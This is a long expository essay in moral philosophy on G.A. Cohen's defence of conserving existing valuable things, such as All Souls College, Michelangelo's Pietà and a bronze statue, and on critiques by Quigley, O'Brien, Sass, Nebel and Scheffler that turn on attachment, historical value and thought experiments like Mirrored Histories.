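| Way of valuing the oak | What Ruth thinks | Who has the reason | What would extinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| For its value | The garden is more beautiful with an oak like this | Anyone who cares about beauty | Equal beauty from another tree |
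| As this thing (particular value) | This beautiful oak should stay | Anyone | The oak's losing its beauty |
| As mine (personal value) | My grandmother planted it | Ruth, and other people for her sake | Ruth's ceasing to care, or learning that her grandmother planted a different tree |
| As given | Not everything in my garden has to suit me | Anyone tempted to remake the tree | Cohen does not say; perhaps learning that a nursery had designed the tree to order |

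If Ruth cares only about the oak's value, she should accept the nursery's offer. If a disease made the tree ugly, she would lose the reason based on the tree's particular value, but it would still be her grandmother's tree. If she sold the house, the buyer could value the oak as the beautiful tree it is, but wouldn't have Ruth's relation to the woman who planted it. Straightening the trunk with cables might leave the tree just as beautiful and just as much hers, so the main objection would be that she should accept the tree as it grew.

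### Quigley's single ground

Ruth would probably not experience these as separate reasons, and Quigley argues that Cohen's three grounds form a single argument. The argument starts from the idea that we become attached to things that make up part of our lives, and that breaking an attachment is painful. This gives us a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over one that nobody is attached to. Accepting the given then explains why it is good for us to form such attachments.

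Quigley builds on the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler's distinction between valuing a thing and merely believing that it is valuable. Someone who dislikes opera can recognise that an opera house is valuable without being disappointed when it closes. Quigley adds that someone may value an opera house she has never visited without being attached to it, because attachment requires familiarity. We become familiar with things by dealing with them regularly and paying them some attention. A mechanic may grow attached to a car in the weeks it takes to rebuild the engine, whereas a scholar absorbed in her work could live somewhere for years and hardly mind leaving.

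Quigley says he remains intimately familiar with a childhood home after its demolition. He thinks people can have a reason to restore what they have lost, and that this reason fades as they get used to its replacement. Sometimes a person can even be attached to something that has never existed. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a slightly finer one she had never imagined. But most attachments are to existing things, because it is much easier to become familiar with them.

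The theory treats the eraser and the statue alike. Cohen placed the eraser under personal value because it had hardly any value of its own. Quigley sees no reason for a sharp division, since Cohen's reluctance to give up the eraser has the same form as a reluctance to give up something beautiful. Cohen might reasonably have kept his eraser even if someone had offered him one with a tiny, attractive picture on it.

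Quigley admits that his reading revises Cohen, but he finds support for it in the essay. Cohen concedes that his view favours a newly made thing over the restoration of the thing it replaced, and turns to personal value to help with this problem. Eaton's reaction to the essay may be further evidence. He found it convincing at the beginning and towards the end, where Cohen discusses his own attachments, but emotionally disconnected in the technical middle. We would expect this if personal value had been making the case for particular value persuasive. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a vivid example can also help people appreciate a true general claim.

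### Why contentment might justify attachment

Attachment can explain conservatism without justifying it. Quigley's justification is that people who are always looking for improvements tend to be less happy than people who are content with what they have. He gives the example of someone who is ready at any moment to leave a spouse for a similar person with slightly better qualities. (He adds that one shouldn't put up with too many faults in a spouse either.)

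Quigley calls the reasons for accepting the given "self-effacing", meaning that they work best when we don't consult them. If someone turned down each improvement by thinking that she would be unhappy unless she accepted more things as given, she would already be making the comparisons that contentment is supposed to spare her.

Accepting a thing as given seems to mean not considering alternatives, whereas a bias affects the decision once we consider them. Quigley suggests two ways to combine acceptance and bias. A moderate conservative might count familiar things as 1.2 times as valuable as they are. She would treat a statue worth 10 as worth 12, so she would turn down a new one worth 11 and accept one worth 13. An extreme conservative, who multiplied by 3, would accept only a new one worth more than 30. With a multiplier, unlike a fixed bias, the sacrifice grows with the value of the thing,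 so the moderate conservative would give up a statue worth 100 only for one worth more than 120.

Alternatively, the bias could affect when we start to deliberate, so that the more conservative someone is, the more harm she will put up with before she considers a change. That is closer to taking things as given, but someone who reconsiders only when her present situation hurts may miss very large improvements, which Quigley agrees we shouldn't pass up, because a fairly good thing doesn't hurt.

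The justification also depends on facts about human psychology. Quigley thinks it plausible that constant striving makes people miserable, but his only evidence is common experience and the long-standing view among consequentialists that we often become happier by aiming at something other than happiness. Some people may thrive on novelty. He leaves open the view that accepting the given is good in itself, or a duty, however happy it makes us.

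### What is lost if particular value reduces to attachment

Quigley's reduction makes conservatism much easier for a maximiser to accept. Severing an attachment causes harm and the disposition to form attachments is valuable, and a maximiser can count both. He concludes that conservatism does not ultimately conflict with maximising value. Cohen thought it did, since he called conservatism an expensive taste.

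In the original statue case, the old statue was worth 10 and the new one 11, with the owner's grief already counted. The harm of breaking the attachment is that grief, so it can't give the owner another reason to refuse. That leaves Quigley's indirect argument that someone with the best disposition might refuse the trade because she doesn't weigh up every offer, and might do better over a lifetime as a result. This resembles what the American philosopher Peter Railton called sophisticated consequentialism, the view that the best results may come from people who don't always try to produce them. But then her refusal is a side effect of a good disposition, and a maximiser can say that she would have done better to accept this trade.

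The reduction also changes the reason for not melting the statue down. Ben refuses because of the statue, but on the attachment theory, the direct reason to refuse is that losing it would harm Ben. If he took a pill that painlessly ended his attachment, that reason would disappear, and the sculptor could go ahead. Ben would presumably refuse the pill, because he thinks the statue would be just as great a loss if he no longer minded. Quigley could reply that people who took such pills regularly would lose a disposition that makes their lives go well. That seems right, but it is a reason to protect the disposition, not the statue.

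Nebel objects that attachment-based views give no protection to things that nobody is attached to, including planets too distant for anyone to know about. Quigley replies that Cohen set out to explain an everyday disposition, and that hardly anyone has everyday feelings about remote planets. He adds that most people with conservative feelings happily eat factory-farmed pigs and cows, which have a far better claim than planets to matter for their own sake. If some of these things do matter in that way, he suggests, we could say that they have moral rights or something similar, without bringing in conservatism.

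This reply is convincing when applied to people. A recluse whom nobody loves still has rights that rule out killing him to make way for someone slightly happier. The reply doesn't help with a fine statue lying forgotten in a sealed vault, because few people think that statues have rights. Cohen's view implies that there is a reason to regret the statue's destruction even if a slightly better one replaces it, while Quigley's implies that there isn't, unless someone finds the statue and grows attached to it. People probably have weaker intuitions about the forgotten statue than about things they live with. This supports Quigley's account of where the disposition comes from, but it doesn't settle whether Cohen was right that the statue deserves some loyalty from a stranger.

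Quigley's theory also covers attachments to things that lack value. Cohen confined the conservative reason to things that are in fact valuable, apart from the special case of personal value, but people also grow attached to bad laws and harmful customs. Quigley calls this an indefensible kind of conservatism, but still counts the pain of giving such things up as a morally significant harm. He imagines people who settle in suburbs when justice permits it and later learn that the suburbs are bad for the climate and for equality. He says that they have done nothing wrong and that their loss matters even if justice requires it. As a defence of existing value, Cohen's theory gives no reason to preserve the suburbs once they have lost theirs, though the residents might still appeal to personal value.

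## What do the college and the artworks show?

Cohen relies heavily on examples in which he expects us to share his reluctance to exchange something good for something better. If Quigley is right, many of these examples work because people are attached to the things they describe. We might also be reluctant because the thing we would lose has a kind of value that its replacement lacks, or a history that makes it more valuable than it looks. An example is strong evidence for particular value only if we would still be reluctant after allowing for all these explanations.

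### All Souls

All Souls, founded in Oxford in 1438, is unusual among colleges in having no undergraduates. Its fellows do research, which the college can fund from its own investments. A proposal that the college also take outside money prompted Cohen's essay.

Suppose a donor's gift would let All Souls support many more scholars, who would write many more good books, but would also give the donor some say in what they studied. Cohen stipulates that the changes he opposes would make the college more valuable overall. He needs this stipulation because a maximiser would also oppose changes that made the college worse.

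Cohen prized the college's independence, and he still thinks there is a reason to keep the college as it is. But every college changes as fellows retire and die and roofs need replacing. All Souls elected its first woman fellow in 1981, after more than five hundred years as a society of men. To explain which changes a college can survive, Cohen appeals to its "central organizing self-conception", roughly its members' shared understanding of what the college is and what it is for. The college survives a change that leaves this self-conception in place, even if much else is different, but it ends if the self-conception is destroyed, although an institution with the same name may carry on in the same buildings.

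Cohen's argument depends on this distinction. Particular value gives us a reason to keep a thing, and accepting a donation doesn't obviously destroy anything. If All Souls survives the change, the particular college that Cohen valued still exists, though it is richer and less independent. He could complain that it had lost something good, but a maximiser would already have counted that loss. To object on the basis of particular value, Cohen has to say that the college he valued would no longer exist.

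It can be difficult to say what a college's self-conception is. A fellow of an earlier generation might have thought that being a society of men was central to All Souls, and have felt in 1981 that the college he knew was gone. Most people would now say that he was mistaken about what was central, but probably because they think that excluding women was not worth preserving. If we decide which features are central partly by asking which ones are valuable, then identifying the college's self-conception depends partly on judging the value in the college.

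All Souls also had personal value for Cohen. The 2011 version uses a fictional college and makes what Otsuka calls "the more disinterested case". The fictional college is better evidence for particular value because nobody has lived there, though readers who have spent happy years somewhere similar may be thinking of their own college.

### The artworks

It is usually easier to tell when someone has destroyed a work of art. Cohen's examples include Michelangelo's *Pietà*, David Hockney's paintings, the bronze statue and the Tintoretto.

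The *Pietà*, a marble sculpture in St Peter's Basilica in Rome, shows Mary holding the dead Christ. In 1972 a man attacked it with a hammer and broke off part of Mary's left arm, and restorers spent months repairing it. Suppose a brilliant sculptor had offered to recarve the damaged block into a slightly finer work. Almost everyone would have been horrified, including many people who had never been to Rome. The *Pietà* is better evidence than the college in this respect, because Quigley thinks that attachment requires familiarity and so can't easily explain their horror as the pain of losing something they were attached to.

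But the *Pietà* is also more than five hundred years old. Michelangelo carved it in his early twenties, and generations of Christians have prayed in front of it. A new sculpture would have none of this history. Someone may refuse the offer simply because they doubt that the new sculpture would be more valuable, however beautiful it was.

Hockney's paintings are a closer comparison. Hockney, a British painter born in 1937, was still working when Cohen wrote the essay, so we can imagine him destroying one of his paintings to make a slightly better one. The new painting would be by the same artist and might have a similar subject. If we still think the loss is regrettable, that is probably not because the old painting was famous or ancient.

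Our reluctance is probably weaker here than with the *Pietà*, and it weakens further as the two works become more alike. Suppose a printer could make a slightly crisper copy of a Hockney etching only by pulping an existing copy. Hardly anyone would regret the loss of the old sheet for its own sake. Cohen could reply that the valuable thing is the image, which survives, and that the sheet merely carries it. This is plausible, but then we need to know why the bronze statue isn't like the sheet.

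These reactions suggest that we are more reluctant to replace a thing when it is harder to match. We would expect this if we were responding, at least partly, to valuable features that the replacement lacks.

### A kind of value that the successor lacks

O'Brien develops this explanation in *Conservatism Reconsidered*. He argues that our judgements about Cohen's cases don't favour the conservative thesis over standard theories of value, which give us no special reason to conserve things. In the case of All Souls, a value pluralist can say that the old college has a kind of value that its successor would lack.

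Suppose the value of All Souls consists of 70 units of scholarship and 30 of independence. After the donation it would have 105 units of scholarship and 5 of independence, so the total would rise from 100 to 110. The pluralist thinks there is a reason to refuse the donation, because the college would lose most of its independence and the additional scholarship would not make up for that. Cohen also thinks there is a pro tanto reason to refuse, so sharing this judgement doesn't tell us which of them is right.

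The pluralist's reason doesn't depend on the college already existing. A founder who must choose between endowing a small independent college and a larger one that relies on sponsors has a reason to choose the independent one, even though neither exists yet, so there is nothing to conserve. If Cohen's reason to keep All Souls is no stronger than her reason to found a college like it, then the example doesn't support a bias towards existing things.

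One might accuse pluralists of inventing kinds of value whenever they need them. They explain our loyalty to All Souls by its independence, and they might then explain our loyalty to the *Pietà* by a kind of value that only the *Pietà* has. Eventually everything we cherish would have its own kind of value. Such a theory could explain any reluctance to replace a thing, and would be hard to tell apart from Cohen's view.

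This is a fair objection to a value of being the *Pietà*, but not to the value of independence. People value independence in courts and newspapers as well as in colleges, and the founder values it before the college exists. Pluralists can avoid the objection if they appeal only to kinds of value that we also recognise when nothing is being replaced. It is also unclear whether Cohen's theory is simpler. He has to add a new sort of reason to favour things, namely that they exist, whereas most pluralists believed in several kinds of value before they considered his examples. Cohen was a pluralist himself, so it is hard for him to object that pluralists recognise too many kinds of value.

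Pluralism has more trouble explaining why the college should refuse the money. By stipulation, the new college would be better overall, even counting the loss of independence. A pluralist who thinks we should always choose the better outcome must accept the donation, with regret. The bias Cohen defends could justify refusing it.

However, people who say that the college should refuse may not have accepted the stipulation. It is easy to picture what All Souls would lose, such as the freedom to study something that no donor cares about, and much harder to picture the college being better on the whole. Someone told that the new college is worth 110 may still think, perhaps without noticing, that a college without independence could not be worth that much. If so, her judgement is not evidence for a bias.

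This explanation fits some of the examples better than others. The *Pietà* has religious meaning as well as beauty, and two Hockneys may differ in mood. The pluralist has the most difficulty with a pair of bronze statues that differ only in beauty. Cases like this are the best evidence for Cohen among his artworks, but they are also the ones in which many people would accept the replacement.

### History as a source of value

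Most obviously, a new work lacks a past. Sass argues that consequentialists can account for this by treating historical significance as a source of final value. Suppose the *Pietà* has 90 units of value for its beauty and 40 for its history. A new sculpture with 100 units for its beauty and none for its history would be worth 30 less, so a maximiser would leave the *Pietà* alone.

Sass thinks this strategy may still leave something out, because we may have stronger reason to preserve a historically significant thing than to bring about something else of equal value. Suppose a city can either save an old synagogue or build a concert hall on the site. The synagogue has 50 units of value, including its historical significance, and the hall will have 55, including any significance it acquires later. The maximiser's reasons are exactly as strong as the value at stake, so he would build the hall.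 If we think the city should save the synagogue, we might raise its value to 60, but we may still think the city should save it if the hall would be worth 65. Sass suggests that we should instead raise the strength of the reason to preserve the synagogue, relative to its value.

Sass offers two non-consequentialist explanations of this extra strength. One is that we owe our cultural and historical heritage what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which means giving something its due weight when we decide what to do. We show a person this respect by taking her rights seriously, whatever we think of her achievements. Similarly, the city might owe the synagogue some respect, which it would fail to show by treating the building as 50 units to set against 55. Sass also suggests that a virtuous person cultivates the right kind of connection with her heritage.

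Sass thinks we may have stronger reason to preserve a burial site out of respect for a living indigenous culture than for one that died out long ago. But the civilisation that built the Pyramids is long gone, and many people would still see their destruction as a great tragedy. Sass leaves open how to weigh a thing's age against its importance to people alive now.

If either of his explanations is right, the *Pietà* supports a narrower view than Cohen's. Respect for heritage gives us a reason to protect the *Pietà* and the synagogue, but not a fine bronze cast last week. Cohen thinks we have a reason to keep the bronze too, because it already exists and is valuable.

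Matthes (2013) argues in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability* that a thing's historical value doesn't guarantee that it is irreplaceable, though some historically valuable things are. On his view, historically significant objects, from heirlooms to artefacts, offer us a connection with the past that we could not otherwise have, and they keep this value even when there are suitable replacements. If he is right, someone can't rule out a better replacement for the *Pietà* just by saying that historic things are irreplaceable.

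Suppose a museum owns two letters that a soldier wrote from the same trench in the same week. Each connects visitors with him, and if one burned, the museum could display the other in its place. It would be strange to conclude from this that neither letter had historical value. The curator might still be sorry to lose the one that burned.

If Matthes is right, the history of the *Pietà* is not enough to show that nothing could replace it. But his argument fits well with one part of Cohen's view. Cohen claimed only that we have reason to regret replacing valuable things, not that they are irreplaceable, and the curator's regret seems reasonable even though the museum has a suitable substitute.

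### Mirrored Histories

O'Brien's case Mirrored Histories is meant to exclude these other explanations. It describes a universe in which time has no beginning or end and only one thing, *o*, is valuable. There are two ways its history might go.

| | Before a certain moment | After that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Ending history | *o* exists | *o* does not exist |
| Beginning history | *o* does not exist | *o* exists |

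In the ending history, *o* has always existed, but it ceases to exist at the moment in question and never returns. In the beginning history, *o* comes into existence at that moment and then lasts for ever. Leaving your own interests aside, do you have any reason to prefer one history to the other?

The two histories contain the very same object, so neither has a kind of value that the other lacks. They also contain it for equally long, because for each day *o* exists before the moment in the ending history, it exists on a day equally far after the moment in the beginning history. Anyone who cares only about how much value there is, and of what kinds, should therefore consider the histories equally good.

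It matters that time has no end. If the universe lasted only a thousand years, *o* would cease to exist when the universe did, even in the beginning history, so it would be lost in both histories.

O'Brien thinks that people who share Cohen's attitude will prefer the beginning history, because *o* is never lost in it. He concludes that, for them, the case favours Cohen's thesis over a wide range of theories that lack a conservative reason. The case is a good test of C3, according to which there is reason to conserve whatever will exist regardless of our choice. Since *o* exists in both histories, C3 gives us reason to conserve it, and only the ending history fails to do so.

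In the earlier grid, the bias added 3 to the value of the old thing for each period in which it continued to exist. If we add 3 for every period in which *o* exists, the two histories still match day for day, so this bonus gives us no reason to prefer either. Anyone who prefers the beginning history must be responding to something else, such as the fact that *o* comes to an end in the other history.

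### Other reasons to prefer the beginning history

The preference might be selfish. If you imagine living at the moment when the histories diverge, you can look forward to a world with something valuable in it in the beginning history, but not in the ending history. O'Brien removes this difference by adjusting when you live. As Quigley describes the revised case, *o* either came into existence just before you became conscious or will cease to exist just after you lose consciousness for the last time, so it exists throughout your life. Quigley accepts this reply and O'Brien's replies to other alternative explanations.

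You might also prefer the beginning history because you care more about the future than the past. Most people would rather have a painful operation behind them than ahead of them, even if the past one hurt more. Someone might feel similarly about goods, and prefer *o* to exist after her death rather than before her birth. To rule this out, we can consider both histories as wholes, without imagining that we live at any particular time in them. If we still prefer the beginning history, our reason isn't that we care more about the future. But it is hard to be sure that we have managed to think about time in this way.

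Another possibility is that we like things to improve. The beginning history starts with nothing of value and ends with something, while the ending history gets worse. Many people think a life that goes from misery to happiness is better than one that goes the other way, even if both contain the same amount of happiness, and they might think the same about the history of a universe.

We can test this by comparing two histories. Suppose that *o* lasts forever in one, and that an equally valuable thing replaces it halfway through the other. Neither history gets better or worse, so someone who cares only about improvement would be indifferent between them. If you would still rather that *o* lasted, you care about more than improvement. This pair is less tightly controlled than O'Brien's, though, because its two histories don't contain the same things, and a person who likes variety might prefer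 the one with the replacement.

### Is destruction bad in itself?

O'Brien can't dismiss one rival explanation, the mere destruction view, which he thinks deserves consideration in its own right. A valuable thing is destroyed in the ending history but not in the beginning history. On this view, such destruction is bad in itself, apart from any value that the world later lacks as a result.

A maximiser can accept this view. Suppose destroying the bronze statue has a value of −2. Replacing the old statue, worth 10, with a new one worth 11 would gain 1 unit and lose 2, so the maximiser would keep the old statue. He would agree with Cohen about what to do without thinking that existing things have any special claim on us. He would be avoiding a bad event, just as he would avoid causing pain.

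The mere destruction view differs from a rule against destroying things. Bader points out that Cohen, drawing on comments by Hurka, distinguished his own bias from such a rule, because conservatism sometimes requires us to preserve a thing and not merely to refrain from destroying it. A maximiser who thinks destruction is bad also has a reason to preserve things, such as rescuing a statue from a flood, since this would prevent their destruction.

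The mere destruction view and Cohen's view do differ on whether to make things that won't last. Suppose a sculptor can carve an ice swan that will give 1 unit of value before it melts. If its melting has a value of −2, it would be better not to carve the swan. That seems wrong, since hardly anyone thinks the swan's short life is a reason against making it. C3 gives no such reason, because the swan will exist only if the sculptor decides to carve it.

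A defender of the mere destruction view could reply that the badness of destroying a thing depends on how valuable the thing is. If the badness is always a fifth of the thing's value, the swan is worth carving, because carving it adds 1 unit of value and the destruction subtracts only 0.2. Destroying the statue still subtracts 2, so the maximiser still keeps it. With this amendment, the view gives plausible answers in both cases.

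The natural explanation of why it is bad to destroy a statue but not a pebble is that the statue is valuable and we have reason to care what happens to it. If so, the mere destruction view relies on something very like particular value, since the arrival of a second statue does not cancel the badness of destroying the first. Anna, who cares only about how much beauty there is, could not accept this. The mere destruction view therefore threatens Cohen's claim that conservatives sacrifice value more than it threatens his claim that we should care about particular things.

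The beginning history lacks a destruction, but it also includes a creation, so someone might prefer it because she thinks it is good when valuable things come into existence. She would have an extra reason to welcome the sculptor's offer to make a new statue, which is the opposite of Cohen's attitude. Mirrored Histories can't distinguish her from a conservative, because both prefer the beginning history.

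### How much weight can the case bear?

Quigley agrees that O'Brien has isolated a purely conservative intuition, and that it may be the source of some of our actual dispositions. But he doubts that it explains much of the everyday reluctance Cohen set out to describe, because the case is extremely abstract. Someone might say that neither history is better than the other, since all that matters is how long a valuable thing exists. Cohen thought that every sane person was somewhat conservative, but Quigley isn't sure that this reply would give us any reason to question the person's sanity. He acknowledges that O'Brien is aware of the problem and presents the case as a test of how strong our conservative intuitions are.

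Some of the weakness may come from how we have to imagine the case. It is hard to care about an unnamed object in an otherwise worthless universe, and we might respond more strongly if we knew that *o* was the *Pietà*. But describing *o* in more detail would bring back the associations that O'Brien wanted to exclude.

Even a firm preference for the beginning history would not show that the bias is large. The histories are equal in every other respect that a standard theory counts, so the slightest bias would decide between them. In Bader's notation, the preference suggests that Δ is greater than zero, but not that it is large enough to justify keeping a statue worth 10 when we could have one worth 11.

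All Souls, where Cohen's thinking about conservatism began, is weak evidence for particular value, because his attachment to the college and the value of its independence can explain most of his reluctance to change it. The *Pietà* mainly supports a richer account of value that includes history and religious meaning, perhaps together with a duty to respect our heritage. Two Hockneys, or two bronze statues, are better evidence because they leave less for these accounts to explain, but our reluctance is also weaker and may amount to no more than regret. Mirrored Histories gives the clearest support, but only to people who already share Cohen's attitude, and they might share it because they think destruction is bad.

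## Why should valuing particular things favour those that already exist?

The vessel argument gives us a reason to care about statues and not only about the beauty in them. But a statue that a sculptor plans to cast would also be a particular statue, and someone could care about that one instead. Even if Cohen is right that we should value things as the particular things they are, he still has to explain why existing things should come first.

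### The painter who prefers her next picture

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, illustrates the problem with a painter called Jill. As Quigley describes her, Jill cares about painting new works. She doesn't care about maximising the amount or total value of art in the world, and she isn't particularly interested in preserving art. Quigley adds that she might even destroy one of her own paintings to make another that she knows will be less valuable.

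Jill can't value her paintings only for their beauty, since she would then never give up a better painting for a worse one. She cares about a particular painting, but one she hasn't painted yet.

Cohen contrasts conservatives with utilitarians by comparing two ways of gaining 5 units of value. We could acquire something worth 5 without destroying anything, or destroy something worth 5 to acquire something worth 10. The utilitarian is indifferent, whereas the conservative prefers the first. Jill isn't indifferent either, but she may well prefer the second if the picture worth 10 is the one she longs to paint. So the contrast shows that conservatives are not utilitarians, but it doesn't show that everyone who cares about particular things is a conservative.

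Quigley bases his version of the case on an example from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, which Cohen discusses in the essay. Cohen took the example seriously, and he says there that a reworked essay would put less emphasis on things that now exist. Quigley thinks Cohen didn't see how much he was conceding. If existing and merely possible statues deserve the same concern, the owner of the bronze statue has as much reason to care about the one the sculptor is planning, and the planned one is better.

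Cohen could make a smaller change than this and extend his concern only to things that will exist whatever we do. This is C3, the best of O'Brien's three versions of the thesis. But C3 doesn't follow from the advice to care about things rather than their value, because Jill can care about her next painting for its own sake even though it will exist only if she chooses to paint it.

Nebel finds the same gap in the logic of the vessel argument. If we should care only about value, we may freely swap one thing for another of equal value. Cohen denies that we should care only about value, but it doesn't follow that we may not make the swap. (If it rains, the umpires will call off the match, but they may also call it off on a dry day because the pitch is flooded.)

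His examples of the $10 bills and Princess Diana's dresses support this point. The dresses have final value, but it isn't obvious that swapping one for another of equal value gives you more to regret than swapping one $10 bill for another.

### Reasons to preserve and reasons to create

Perhaps Cohen needs another premise, that we have stronger reasons to preserve valuable things than to create them. Sass defends such a premise for some things. In his example, a town can keep its old cathedral or replace it with a theme park, and it may seem that the town should keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose between building one and building the theme park. Sass stipulates that the new cathedral would gain the same kind of historical significance as the old one by the time the theme park could open. Even so, it might seem reasonable to build the theme park.

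Suppose the reason to build the theme park has a strength of 95. We can explain both choices if the reason to preserve the old cathedral has a strength of 98 and the reason to build a new one has a strength of 90. We couldn't explain them if a single value for the cathedral fixed the strength of both reasons, because that value would have to be both more and less than 95.

A maximiser might reply that existing makes a cathedral more valuable, so the old one is worth more than the planned one. Sass finds this odd, partly because philosophers don't usually think of existence as a property. He also points out that we don't normally think a theme park or a state of happiness becomes more valuable because it already exists, so the maximiser would have to explain why existence adds value in some cases and not others.

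As with the synagogue, Sass explains the extra strength by our relation to our heritage, so his premise doesn't apply to a newly cast bronze. Cohen wanted a more general principle, which Nebel calls existential conservatism: if an existing thing has final value, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value. This principle would cover the bronze, but Nebel thinks it is wrong in several other cases.

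### Sandcastles and pleasures

Nebel's first cases are sandcastles and chalk drawings on pavements. We may be sorry when the rain washes away a drawing, but Nebel thinks we have no reason to preserve it for as long as possible. Cohen says it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to end, and he could say the same about chalk drawings. But Nebel thinks we would have no reason to preserve chalk drawings for ever even if we could.

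One explanation is that a drawing is valuable partly because it won't last. The American philosopher Seana Shiffrin suggests something similar about conversations and musical performances. Nebel replies that if we let the drawing fade because preserving it would reduce its value, we seem to care mainly about its value, which is the attitude Cohen condemned. He adds that we would have no conservative reason to keep the drawing even if keeping it didn't affect its value.

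That judgement is less certain. If a chalk drawing by Michelangelo survived on a pavement in Florence, the city would surely cover it with glass. But we would probably want to preserve it because it was old and by Michelangelo, and most pavement drawings are neither.

Nebel's example of pleasure is harder for Cohen to answer. Suppose you are enjoying the warmth of a bath, and you could replace this sensation with a slightly more pleasant one by adding hot water. The pleasure you feel now exists and has final value, so existential conservatism implies that you have a reason to keep it. But it seems you have no such reason and should add the water.

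Nebel limits this example to purely sensory pleasures. Parents would not welcome an abrupt end to the pleasure they take in their children's achievements, even if it let them take more pleasure in a good meal. He says that welcoming it would be an inappropriate response to the value of the children or of what they had achieved. Pleasure in the warmth of the bath isn't a response to anything of independent value, so this objection doesn't apply to replacing it.

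Cohen could avoid this problem by limiting his principle to certain kinds of valuable thing, which is how *Conservatism Reconsidered* reads him. He would then have to explain why the principle covers statues but not pleasures, and it wouldn't be enough to say that statues exist and have final value.

### The fake Aristotle and the record label

Conservatives often want to restore things as well as keep them. Aristotle's *Poetics* is supposed to have had a second book, which is lost, and we would have reason to recover it if we could. Existential conservatism doesn't give us this reason, because it applies only to things that exist. That might not matter, since we could have other reasons to want the book.

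But suppose we find a fake of Aristotle's second book, written by Averroes, a twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle. The fake may have final value, so existential conservatism gives us a reason to preserve it. Nebel thinks we would have reason to destroy it if that were the only way to recover Aristotle's original, and that our loyalty should be to the original.

Nebel then imagines that All Souls accepts outside funding, admits undergraduates, hosts birthday parties for small children and becomes a Christian rock record label. Just afterwards, its fellows can reverse these changes. Cohen would surely have supported the reversal, but his principle gives the fellows some reason to preserve what the college has become and no conservative reason to restore what it was.

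A defender of existential conservatism could point out that these reasons can be outweighed. If the old college was worth 100 and the record label is worth 60, a bias of 8 in favour of what exists won't justify keeping the record label. Quigley makes a similar criticism of Nebel's examples. Most people think Averroes's fake is less valuable than Aristotle's original, and the record label less valuable than the college, so we don't need any kind of conservatism to explain why we should bring the originals back.

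The problem remains if the new college is worth 101, one more than the old. On Monday, before the changes, someone with a bias of 8 opposes them because they would add only 1 unit of value. If she loses the vote and the new college exists on Tuesday, her bias of 8 and the extra unit of value both give her reason to oppose reversing the changes. Few people who loved the old college would start to favour the new one overnight.

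### Scheffler on attachment

Scheffler thinks the missing reason lies in what it is to value something. He defended this view, and compared it with Cohen's conservatism, in a lecture that the University of Oxford published as *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015). Nebel calls Scheffler's view attitudinal conservatism. On this view, if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when we could replace it with something of equal or greater value.

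Scheffler's argument for favouring existing things draws on his account of valuing. To value a thing, he holds, is to believe that it is valuable, to be vulnerable to certain emotions about it, and to see it as giving us reasons to act. Someone who values an antique rug that has been in her family for generations will be distressed if moths get into it. She will also think she has reasons to look after it that other people don't have, and that she doesn't have for other antique rugs.

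1. Valuing a thing involves being attached to it.
2. We can be attached only to things with which we are acquainted.
3. We can't be acquainted with something that has never existed.
4. So we can't now value a possible replacement in the way that we value the thing we have.
5. If we value something that is worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it.
6. So we have a reason to preserve the thing we value, and no matching reason to create the replacement.

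Scheffler asks what it would mean to be as attached to the children we will have one day as we are to the children we have. If this makes no sense, anyone who values anything must be biased towards some existing things. He takes this to vindicate Cohen's claim that every sane person has something of the conservative disposition.

The first four steps describe our attitudes, and step 5 turns them into reasons. In a review of Scheffler's book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves worries that parts of it only describe what we already care about. She is discussing his view of future generations, but her worry applies here too. Telling the rug's owner that attachment makes people want to preserve things explains why she refuses to sell it, but she may still want to know whether she ought to refuse.

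Scheffler has a partial answer, because step 5 applies only to things worth valuing. The owner's attachment to the rug is a fitting response to something valuable. But a new rug might be worth valuing more, and she can predict that she would come to love it. Scheffler still has to explain why her present attachment should count for more than the attachment she would form to the new one.

Jill's case fits Scheffler's view. Since she isn't attached to her finished paintings, she has no reason of this kind to preserve them, though someone who had bought one would. Scheffler also says that we can value our plans before we carry them out, because the plans already exist. If Jill has been planning her next painting for years, her attachment to the plan gives her a reason to carry it out, which may be stronger than any reason to keep an old canvas. Attachment therefore usually favours existing things,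 but for some people it may favour making something new.

### What attachment explains

Nebel agrees that attitudinal conservatism deals well with the cases that trouble Cohen's view. It explains why we should regret losing a thing even when we gain something just as valuable, since it is reasonable to regret losing something we are rightly attached to. It also explains why we let a chalk drawing fade. People who love such drawings love them partly as things that don't last, so they needn't see any reason to preserve them.

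We want pleasant sensations from a bath, but we don't become attached to individual ones. Nebel adds that we may value certain kinds of pleasure. It would be regrettable if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure and gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, even if they felt better overall. But someone who values a kind of pleasure has no reason to cling to one instance of it when she could have a better one.

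Attachment also explains the wish to restore things. If All Souls became a record label, its fellows would at first still be attached to the old college, or to their memories of it, and not yet to the label. Over the years their loyalties might shift, and they might eventually have reason to keep the label. Nebel finds this plausible, since we can't be expected to stay loyal for ever to whatever we valued first.

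Like C2, Scheffler's view can lead an owner to book a replacement for a statue and then cancel it, if she becomes attached to the statue in the meantime. But here the reversal seems less strange, because she has changed. Similarly, people often agree to foster a puppy for a month and then can't bring themselves to give it back.

### Things that nobody loves

Nebel objects that attitudinal conservatism covers too little. He says that he doesn't value opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or other people's children, but that it would be wrong of him to let them be destroyed if he could easily prevent it, even to make way for things he does value.

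One possible explanation is that he would harm the people who do value them. However, losing a thing can sometimes benefit the person who values it. Suppose a fire would destroy your favourite rug, making your life worse by 5 units, but you would then buy a rug that you came to love more, making it better by 6. You would be better off overall. Nebel thinks that a neighbour who could easily put out the fire should still do so. Her reason might simply be to respect your wishes, even when following them isn't best for you. But this explanation also depends on someone caring about the rug.

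Nebel therefore turns to things that nobody values. He thinks we would have reason to save a great work of art or an ecosystem even if nobody appreciated it. He thinks we also have reason to save distant planets that nobody is acquainted with, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones.

Quigley replies that hardly anyone has everyday feelings about remote planets. This reply is weaker for an unappreciated masterpiece, because most of us have heard of painters whose work nobody wanted until after they died. But Quigley also has another doubt about the planets. He suggests that Otsuka's asteroid example may show that beautiful remote things deserve to be preserved, but not clearly that they deserve this more than they deserve to be created. This seems right. If we could either save a beautiful asteroid that nobody will ever see or create a slightly more beautiful one, it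 is hard to feel much pull towards saving the existing one.

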